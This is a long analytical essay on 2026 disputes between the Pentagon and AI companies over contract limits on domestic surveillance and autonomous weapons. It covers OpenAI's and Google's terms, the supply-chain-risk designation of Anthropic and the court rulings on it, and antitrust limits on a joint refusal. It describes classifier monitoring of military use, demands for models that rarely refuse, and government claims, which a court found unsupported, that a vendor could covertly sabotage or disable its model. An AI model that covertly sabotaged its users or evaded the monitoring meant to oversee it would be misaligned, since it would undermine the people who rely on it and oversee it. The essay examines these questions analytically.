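OpenAI's first surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with existing legal authorities. This arguably allowed monitoring that had some constraints, or that used information the government did not consider private. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic an explicit ban on collecting such information in bulk.

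The additions OpenAI announced on 2 March are considerably stronger. Under them, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. They also record that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought commercially. This appears to go beyond existing law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse such data without a warrant. The day after the announcement, however, sources told Axios that the two sides had not formally signed the new language (*Scoop*, 2026).

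Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". US agencies have long argued that they may keep Americans' messages if they pick them up while spying on foreigners, which they call incidental collection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". This criticism is fair for data on Americans that arrives mixed with foreign intelligence, but less convincing when an agency buys a database of Americans' movements, because such a purchase is deliberate.

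### Did OpenAI fix today's law into the contract?

If "lawful" means whatever the law allows at the time, the government can widen its permissions without asking OpenAI. This would be especially easy for weapons, because the department can rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says such changes would not apply, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today".

The published text supports OpenAI on one point. The contract's requirement to test AI in autonomous weapons cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, so the department probably could not avoid that requirement by issuing a new directive. But the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the opening permission refers only to "applicable law".

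The surveillance clause names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress has amended both laws many times since passing them in those years, so naming them does little to tie the clause to their 2026 versions. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the department from changing the policies it cited.

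OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had meant the law as it stood at signing. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted considered this a very unusual reading. OpenAI's intention would matter more if the Pentagon shared it, but the department has not publicly said so. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that the two sides might understand the contract differently.

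### Can software enforce more than a policy?

OpenAI's best argument is that the wording matters less than who runs the model. It says other AI companies reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's later findings about Anthropic partly support this criticism.

The Pentagon uses OpenAI's models through the cloud, and OpenAI says it will not install them on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses of the model, and can update them. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances also take part. OpenAI says these measures let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Before the deal, a source told Axios that "the whole game" was building this kind of infrastructure and having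 oversight of how the military used it.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is plausible for a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio. But Astral Codex Ten replied that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot does. A model in the cloud could also choose targets and send a list to simpler weapons. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out some autonomous weapons but not all.

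The critics also doubted that OpenAI's staff could supervise a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. Staff could still examine a sample of flagged requests in the cloud, which is more than Anthropic could do, but OpenAI has not explained how its experts would do this.

What OpenAI can enforce depends mostly on whether its software may refuse a lawful request that crosses a red line. If it may, OpenAI could enforce limits stricter than those in its contract; otherwise, its classifiers mostly enforce the law as the Pentagon interprets it. According to thezvi, the negotiators cared so much about the words "all lawful use" because they believed those words would make it illegal to design safeguards to refuse lawful, otherwise safe requests. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, but it has not published the clause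 granting this.

Altman's remarks leave the answer unclear. According to The Decoder, he said OpenAI did not want a say in specific lawful military actions but did want to use its expertise to design a safe system. He also told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. A general filter against domestic surveillance could fit both statements, as long as OpenAI did not have to approve individual operations. But if an official complained that the filter had blocked a lawful search, OpenAI would have to decide whether the filter was a safety feature or an attempt to control a military decision.

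### What the released records add

The Intercept obtained records that begin with the Pentagon's four agreements with AI companies in July 2025. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. The Intercept reported that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and that all four contracts provided for the companies and the department to share information with each other.

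The companies also had to forecast the risks of their own future models, because the Pentagon reasoned that they knew best what was coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the dangers of their own products was a conflict of interest. Her objection also applies to OpenAI's classifiers, because OpenAI decides whether the Pentagon has violated the usage limits while wanting to keep the contract.

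An expanded version of the 2025 contract, numbered P00003, also bears directly on OpenAI's control over refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes how it called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate page shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

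OpenAI said that it had rejected the phrase and that the document was an earlier draft. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days after that said it was not the final version. The Pentagon then said that the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

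The denials are probably accurate about the phrase itself, because both parties made them during an ongoing lawsuit over the records. But neither has released the correct version. The 27 February update, which allowed classified use, has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all of its text. At the least, the records show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, which is hard to reconcile with letting OpenAI decide freely what its safeguards block.

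The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wanting few refusals. The public version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an army that may lawfully carry out such strikes has little use for a product that won't discuss them. Khlaaf thought minimal refusal probably meant few or no safeguards. But she also worried that private companies were making decisions about warfare that belong to states, which is close to the Pentagon's objection.

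### Google's reported terms

Google's contract reportedly says the company's models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" either without suitable human oversight and control. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes this wording and a statement that the agreement gives no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

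Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not". In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" can be read as advice. The words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, Google's terms would not even advise against mass surveillance that a person properly supervised.

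Axios, citing The Information, reported that Google must adjust its safety settings on request, which would reverse the arrangement that OpenAI describes. If Google's model refused a lawful request, the department could ask Google to make it comply, and Google would have little basis for saying no. The no-veto clause covers only lawful decisions, so Google could still object to an illegal use if it found out about it.

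### An analyst with purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon analyst is looking for foreign spies around a missile base in Wyoming. The analyst buys a month of phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to find every phone that repeatedly passed the base, work out where each owner lives and works, and write a profile of each person. The search might find a spy, but it would also profile thousands of Americans who live nearby.

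The Pentagon would probably consider this lawful. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and the department told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved. A judge might disagree, because a 2018 Supreme Court decision protects some phone location records, but the analyst would not need a judge's approval first.

Anthropic's former terms would very likely forbid profiling thousands of people as mass surveillance, even if it was legal. The model might refuse the request. If it did not, the monitoring software might give the request a high risk score, but Anthropic would never see it. The profiles would be finished long before the company could complain.

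**OpenAI.** Before the March additions, the analyst could have argued that data on sale to anyone was not private information. The additions seem to forbid the search, because they mention commercially acquired data. But Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around them. The lawyer could argue that analysing purchased records is not "surveillance", because the contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in which the word means roughly the interception of communications. The lawyer could also argue that a single search is not "tracking" or "monitoring", because both mean following a target over time.

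Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but his argument can be judged on its merits. It seems strained in this case because the clause would have little reason to mention purchased data if using such data could never break it, and a profile built from a month of someone's movements looks a lot like tracking. His argument works better for a narrower question, such as which phones were near the base on one night. Carson himself thought the new language was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith.

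OpenAI's classifiers might also flag the request. They could probably detect that the coordinates were in Wyoming, but not whether the analyst had bought the data or obtained it with a warrant. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to block a search that the Pentagon considered lawful. It should not face that decision if the analyst worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, because OpenAI says the department's intelligence agencies cannot use its services without a new agreement. Carson doubted that the contract contained this restriction, since it would prevent analysts working on the war with Iran from using the model.

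**Google.** Under Google's reported terms, this search would almost certainly go ahead. The analyst could argue that it was lawful and that a human was overseeing it, and the terms would amount at most to advice against it. If the model refused, the department could ask Google to change the settings.

### Weak wording as partial defection

A company that accepts the government's demand but keeps a weak version of its red line has partly defected. It can still tell staff and customers that it opposes mass surveillance, while the government gets most of the uses it wanted. The Decoder reported that Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, argued that the leading AI companies had no coherent policies on military use and kept their terms deliberately vague.

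Weak wording can make a joint refusal less stable by reducing the backlash against the first company to accept. In the earlier assurance game, a backlash of 150 made accepting alone worth slightly less than joint refusal. If a reassuring clause cut the backlash to 100, accepting alone would be worth 100 instead of 50, and the company would do better by signing than by refusing with the others. Even a clause that didn't restrict the government at all could have this effect if enough staff and customers believed it did.

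Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to detect defection. A company that hears a competitor has "kept its red lines" would have to read the contract, which may be classified, to tell whether the competitor won a real concession. Rozenshtein said that OpenAI could settle the doubts about its deal only by publishing the contract. Publication would also help other companies, which could ask for the same wording if it was strong or stop treating OpenAI as an ally if it was weak.

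However, a company can compromise without defecting. In OpenAI's March additions, the Pentagon appears to concede something it had refused Anthropic days earlier. A limit that the government accepts and a company can monitor may also protect more people than a stricter one that nobody can check. The Pentagon never hid that it wanted the law to set the limits. If a clause merely repeats the law, the company that presents it as a red line is more to blame than the government for any confusion.

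### Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel

Two disputes over cloud services for the Israeli government show how much the enforcement of usage policies depends on a supplier's right to cut off its customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

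Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had reviewed its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's data. He said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

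This is a rare case of a large technology company enforcing a surveillance ban against a foreign military. Microsoft could enforce it because the unit was using its commercial cloud, where Microsoft could switch services off. But it acted only after journalists had shown it what to investigate. It also kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, so the cut-off cost it much less than ending the whole relationship would have.

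Google and Amazon reportedly gave up this power in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract they won in 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that the contract barred the companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if the government broke their terms of service. Israel could reportedly use the services for almost anything that Israeli law allowed. Google had earlier said that ministries using Nimbus agreed to follow its acceptable use policy. Both accounts could be true, but a company can do little to enforce a policy if it has promised not to cut off a customer that breaks it.

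Israel understandably wanted such a promise, because a government that moves its records to foreign companies' servers could lose access to them if employees, shareholders or a foreign court pressured the supplier. The Pentagon had the same worry that Claude might refuse a request during a raid.

Sources told the Guardian that after the original report, Unit 8200 planned to move the phone recordings to Amazon's cloud. If it did so under the Nimbus terms, Microsoft's enforcement of its ban would have sent the data to Amazon, which had promised not to enforce such a ban.

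## Punishing a supplier that refuses, and what courts allow

After Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause in February 2026, the Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, told military contractors to stop doing business with it, and ordered every federal agency to drop its products. A court in California has since struck down most of these measures, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld one. The first ruling against the government came almost a month after OpenAI had signed.

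### How far each measure reaches

The measures differ mainly in how many of a company's customers they affect.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Legal basis | Outcome for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the contract | One customer | Ordinary procurement rules | Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may do this |
| Exclude the company from military systems | The Pentagon, and contractors' work for it | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | One court struck down the § 3252 designation; another upheld the § 4713 one |
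| Bar military contractors from all dealings with it | Every company that sells to the military, even in its civilian business | None, as the government conceded | Struck down |
| Order every agency to stop using it | The whole federal government | A presidential directive that cited no statute | The court ruled against the agencies that had cut Anthropic off |
| Force the company to supply | The company itself | Defense Production Act | Threatened but never used |

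The Pentagon could easily have ended its own contract. A commentary in Lawfare argued that the government needed no special powers to stop using a supplier. But ending the contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military.

A supply-chain-risk designation can also apply to those products. Congress wrote § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive, according to the same commentary. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. The second statute, § 4713, dates from 2018 and lets the head of an agency exclude risky information technology more generally. Both statutes require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are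 not reasonably available.

In court, the Justice Department read the § 3252 designation narrowly. According to *ICYMI*, a note on the litigation from the law firm Wiley, the department said contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work, and could use it as a tool to write software for a military system as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February had gone much further, declaring that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a caterer on an army base from using Claude to do its accounts. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it. But he never withdrew the announcement, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon could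 have enforced it by quietly denying further work to companies that disobeyed.

President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products covered agencies with no national security role. Within days, the personnel office, the housing finance regulator and the Treasury had stopped using Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

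### A risk and a necessity

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth had threatened to use it as an alternative to the designation.

It's unclear whether the Act would have worked. The government might have argued that an order under the Act overrides a usage policy, because dropping a contract term leaves the product unchanged. A demand for a version of Claude trained to refuse less would have been harder to defend, since companies can generally reject such orders for things they don't supply. Anthropic could also have argued, as Apple did in 2016, that the government cannot force a company to write software.

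Like Amodei, the California court saw a contradiction between calling Anthropic essential and calling it a danger, and it treated the threat as evidence against the designation.

Both claims can be true, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that may be the most dangerous kind of dependence. But the remedies conflict. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, forcing the company to build more of them would have increased the danger. The six-month phase-out is easier to explain, since replacing a system used in operations takes time. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the matter was too urgent to hear Anthropic first.

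### What Anthropic lost, and what the government kept using

Before any court had ruled, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. That work was unrelated to defence.

Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. Two billion dollars would be about a tenth of its expected revenue of $18 billion. Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, and the losses it documented were much smaller. The government noted that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown in the spring, but the court gave this little weight because its injunction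 of 26 March had already blocked the measures at issue in that court.

A designated company can also lose business that the law would let it keep. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor gains little by testing the limits of the ban if another model is nearly as good.

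The government remained interested in Anthropic's products. The military used Claude in the war with Iran, and news reports in April said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the Mythos model. NASA had ended at least some access to Anthropic's services around the start of March, but by mid-April it was reportedly deploying Mythos. The government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

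### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, may review an exclusion under § 4713. The company challenged the exclusion there and everything else before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The § 3252 designation and the two wider directives | The § 4713 designation |
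| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, promptly afterwards |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | Designation upheld |

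The statutes' different wording explains part of this. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that this language covers secret hostile acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Section 4713 requires only that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or manipulate its use, which is easier to apply to a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks.

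Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His notices to congressional committees did not discuss any less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. He dated his four-page memo Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

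The courts disagreed more directly on free speech. Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, and then whether the government would have done the same without them. She relied heavily on the government's words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The same usage limits had applied for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

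The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since it tied the designation to the contract clause and not to criticism. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority similarly held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential.

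Both explanations are probably partly true. The refusal can explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its own systems, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. Since the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower measure, its ruling is compatible with Lin's on the two wider directives. The courts still conflict on the Pentagon's own exclusion, because Lin also found that the § 3252 designation was retaliation.

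They also conflict on the hearing. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor company that the Pentagon had publicly labelled a Chinese military company. That decision required the government to give notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. Section 4713, which applied in Anthropic's case, expressly lets an agency delay notice for an urgent national security reason, and the majority found that the department had notified the company promptly and then heard its objections fairly.

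On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented in September, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also argues that the majority misread the statute, relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

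On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. Morse's evidence is that the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with California also make a rehearing more likely.

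### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful military use?

The government has a serious argument that private companies should not limit what an army may lawfully do. Its three premises concern elected control, operational reliability and trust in the vendor.

The first premise is that voters choose the people who command the military but did not elect Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer, who filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, put the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the mission depends on.

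Anthropic replied that it agreed about who makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A seller that openly says what it won't provide and helps the buyer go elsewhere has not taken over the buyer's decision. Voters also control the military through Congress, which gave the secretary power to exclude suppliers only under certain conditions.

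The complaint about a veto is strongest when the government has no other supplier. In February, Claude was the only model running on classified networks, so Anthropic's limits did restrict what the military could do in the short term. By May the Pentagon had eight other companies and much less reason to complain of a veto. A joint refusal is hardest to justify democratically when it works best, because if every capable company declined the same lawful use, the state could not buy it anywhere and the companies would be overruling an elected government.

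The companies could answer that the state could still build its own model or ask Congress for a law requiring them to supply one, which would force a public debate. That seems a fair answer on surveillance, where Anthropic complains that Congress has not caught up with the technology. It is less convincing during a war, when a debate in Congress may take longer than the military can wait.

The second premise is that soldiers need tools that work when they use them. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The Justice Department argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were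 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit's majority added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Anthropic told the California court that a delivered model doesn't change on its own, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version with realistic requests before approving it. The government did not dispute this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version, which the Pentagon was not using.

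Testing cannot cover every situation, so the judges were right that some uncertainty remains. But that uncertainty comes from how all such models work, and it is a better reason to keep a second supplier than to exclude one. If a model's ability to refuse makes its maker a supply-chain risk, the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI. OpenAI says it runs safety software that can block military requests as they arrive, which Anthropic could not do. The main difference is that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement.

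The third premise is that a company with strong objections may act on them secretly. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during combat if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. After the government retreated from its claim about a back door, it argued that the company might hide a flaw in a future version.

Lin found nothing to support the step from open disagreement to covert sabotage. Sabotage would have been surprising after months of cordial talks, and a company planning it would do better to sign the contract and say nothing. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed, a concern that did not depend on suspecting sabotage. Lin gave that episode less weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did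 not object to the use.

The Pentagon usually knows more than courts about which suppliers it can trust. According to a commentary in Just Security, judges would have strong reasons to defer if the department had simply concluded that Claude was unsuitable for sensitive work, but the case is different when officials use a security power to punish public advocacy. That distinction is sensible, but judges can apply it only when officials reveal their motives, as Hegseth did.

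Together, the three premises make a good case that the Pentagon may choose a supplier that imposes no limits. The case for excluding Anthropic from subcontracts is weaker, but arguable because a contractor might otherwise bring the same limits back into a military system. None of the premises is a reason to make civilian agencies, or companies with no military work, stop using Claude.

### Who backed Anthropic, and what they defended

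The D.C. Circuit listed 15 amicus briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired officers, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, civil-liberties groups and Catholic moral theologians. None of the briefs came from a company that develops a competing model. Fifteen companies, several of them direct competitors, signed a single brief for Apple in 2016.

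Trade associations represented rivals indirectly. TechNet (2026) filed a brief with three other associations, including CCIA, whose members include large technology companies. This lets members oppose the government without putting their own names on the brief, which matters to companies negotiating with the Pentagon.

The trade associations defended their members' ability to plan their business. In California they described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and contractors who did not know which products they had to rebuild. They feared the government could do the same to any member without findings or a hearing. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the court had widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. A company can share these worries and still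 be happy to sell the Pentagon a model for every lawful use.

Most of the other groups also put more weight on Anthropic's right to refuse than on its reasons. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argued that the government had used its buying power to restrict speech outside the contract and that this would destabilise markets. The civil-liberties groups likewise relied on free speech, which would also protect a company that criticised the Pentagon for being too cautious.

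Employees of OpenAI and Google came closer to defending the limits. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the punishment would discourage debate among those who best understand how the technology could cause catastrophic harm. The theologians were presumably also more concerned with the limits than with procurement law.

Microsoft was the most prominent company to support Anthropic under its own name. In March it filed a brief in California asking the court to pause the designation. It also wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put machines in a position to start a war on their own, which is close to both red lines. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, since it had invested in Anthropic and sold products containing Claude. Its brief did not commit it to refuse anything, and by May it was one of the Pentagon's eight classified suppliers.

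### The law firms that settled and the ones that sued

A year earlier, the same administration had tried a similar punishment on large law firms. In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against five firms whose past clients, cases or staff he objected to: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances and access to government buildings. They also put pressure on government contractors that hired the firms, so like Hegseth's order to contractors, they targeted private customers.

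Paul Weiss settled six days after its order. Eight other firms, none of them under an order, made similar deals by mid-April. Together the nine promised about $940 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported.

The other four firms sued, and four different trial judges struck down the orders between 2 May and 27 June 2025. The government appealed. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop the appeals but reversed itself the next day, so the firms still had to defend the rulings.

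A lack of legal protection does not easily explain the settlements. On 12 March 2025, two days before Trump issued the order against Paul Weiss, a judge temporarily blocked most of the one against Perkins Coie. Paul Weiss therefore knew that a firm could sue and get quick relief. But its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that clients might leave whatever a court decided, and complained that competitors were already approaching the firm's clients and lawyers.

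More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but few of the largest did. The largest firms had the most government-sensitive clients to lose, and those clients could easily move to another large firm. The AI companies behaved similarly, and most of the public support came from trade groups, individuals and organisations that did not compete for the contracts.

The law firms fit the game theory model's prediction about penalties better than the Pentagon dispute does. Eight firms settled under the threat of an order, so the government never had to issue one against them. One settlement seems to have encouraged others, since it showed that the president would make a deal and roughly what a firm would have to offer.

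Perkins Coie could keep its independence by winning its own case, because Paul Weiss's promise of free legal work gave the government nothing that belonged to Perkins Coie. The AI companies, however, were selling substitutes. Even if Anthropic won every lawsuit and kept its own limits, the Pentagon could still use OpenAI's or Google's models for purposes Anthropic prohibits, as far as their contracts allow.

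### What a court victory can do after the others have signed

The timing of the California rulings gives some evidence on whether fear of punishment led the other companies to sign. OpenAI signed before any court had ruled. But Lin blocked the § 3252 designation and the wider directives on 26 March, a month before Google signed and five weeks before the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies. Those companies accepted the Pentagon's terms knowing that a judge considered the harshest measures probably illegal.

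Lin's order gave incomplete protection, because the D.C. Circuit had left the other designation in force on 8 April. A cautious company might also have doubted that the order would survive an appeal. But the order probably removed most of the threat to a company's civilian business, and still no company held out for Anthropic's limits. The contracts themselves, and the knowledge that OpenAI had already signed, probably better explain why the others accepted.

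The August ruling may matter more in the next dispute. Lin found that the government had meant to make an example of Anthropic, presumably as a warning to other AI companies and defence contractors. If her decision stands, officials will find it harder to threaten a company's entire business over one contract. In the model, this reduces the expected penalty for refusing, which can make joint refusal possible again among patient companies.

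However, much of that ruling depended on how openly officials had insulted Anthropic. Lin distinguished the case from one in which an appeals court had allowed a presidential order with a plausible security rationale and no retaliatory language. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no authority to issue his directive, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked it. A future administration could stand a better chance in court by writing a calmer order, but that order would deter other companies somewhat less because nobody would have announced it as a punishment.

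The September ruling increases the risk for the next company that refuses a Pentagon demand. If it stands, the Pentagon may be able to exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts largely because the supplier rejected a term and trains its model to decline some tasks. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that this leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Exclusion is much less severe than a ban on all dealings with military contractors, but a company that depends on defence customers could still lose most of its business. The threat would therefore put the most pressure on the companies the Pentagon most wants to influence.

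Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would leave its rivals' contracts in place. To restore a joint refusal, OpenAI, Google and the others would have to give up revenue they now receive, which is harder than declining a contract they never had. If the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, it could compete for Pentagon work again, but Hegseth's policy would still require it to accept "any lawful use".

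## What competitors may agree, and alternatives to an agreement

AI companies that wanted to restore a joint refusal could promise each other not to sell their AI for a particular use. In the US such a promise might be illegal, because antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The closest Supreme Court judgments concern lawyers, engineers, dentists, civil rights campaigners and railways, and they don't settle the question.

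In a hypothetical pact, four AI companies agree never to supply models for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They keep selling the Pentagon everything else and don't ask for more money.

### A boycott of a government customer

In 1983, about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C. handled most of the court-appointed cases for poor defendants that did not go to public defenders. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. When the mayor said there was no money for a raise, they agreed to stop taking new cases starting on 6 September, and about 90% of them did. Within ten days, officials thought the system was close to collapse, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The city raised the rate to $35, and the lawyers went back to work on 21 September.

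The boycott worked because the city could find nobody to replace the lawyers, which is the reason the game theory model suggests. At most 13 of the regulars kept taking cases, and they soon had more than they could handle. But a single AI company that defected could probably serve a whole defence ministry.

The Court held that the boycott was illegal, even though the customer was a government with a constitutional duty to buy the service. It was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that defendants got better representation afterwards, but neither excused the agreement. The FTC, which brought the case, did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power.

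The AI pact would likewise be an agreement among competitors to withhold something from a government. The main difference is that the lawyers wanted more money, a fact the Court relied on repeatedly. But the Court also warned in a footnote that protecting every boycott based on sincere constitutional concerns would let "the government's contractors in nearly all areas" escape antitrust law by relying on their own theory of what the government must do. The Pentagon makes much the same complaint about private vetoes.

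### Safety and quality as defences

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had decided that competition is good for buyers, and competitors cannot justify restricting it by arguing that Congress was wrong. In the lawyers' case, the Court repeated that Congress's decision covers safety as well as price.

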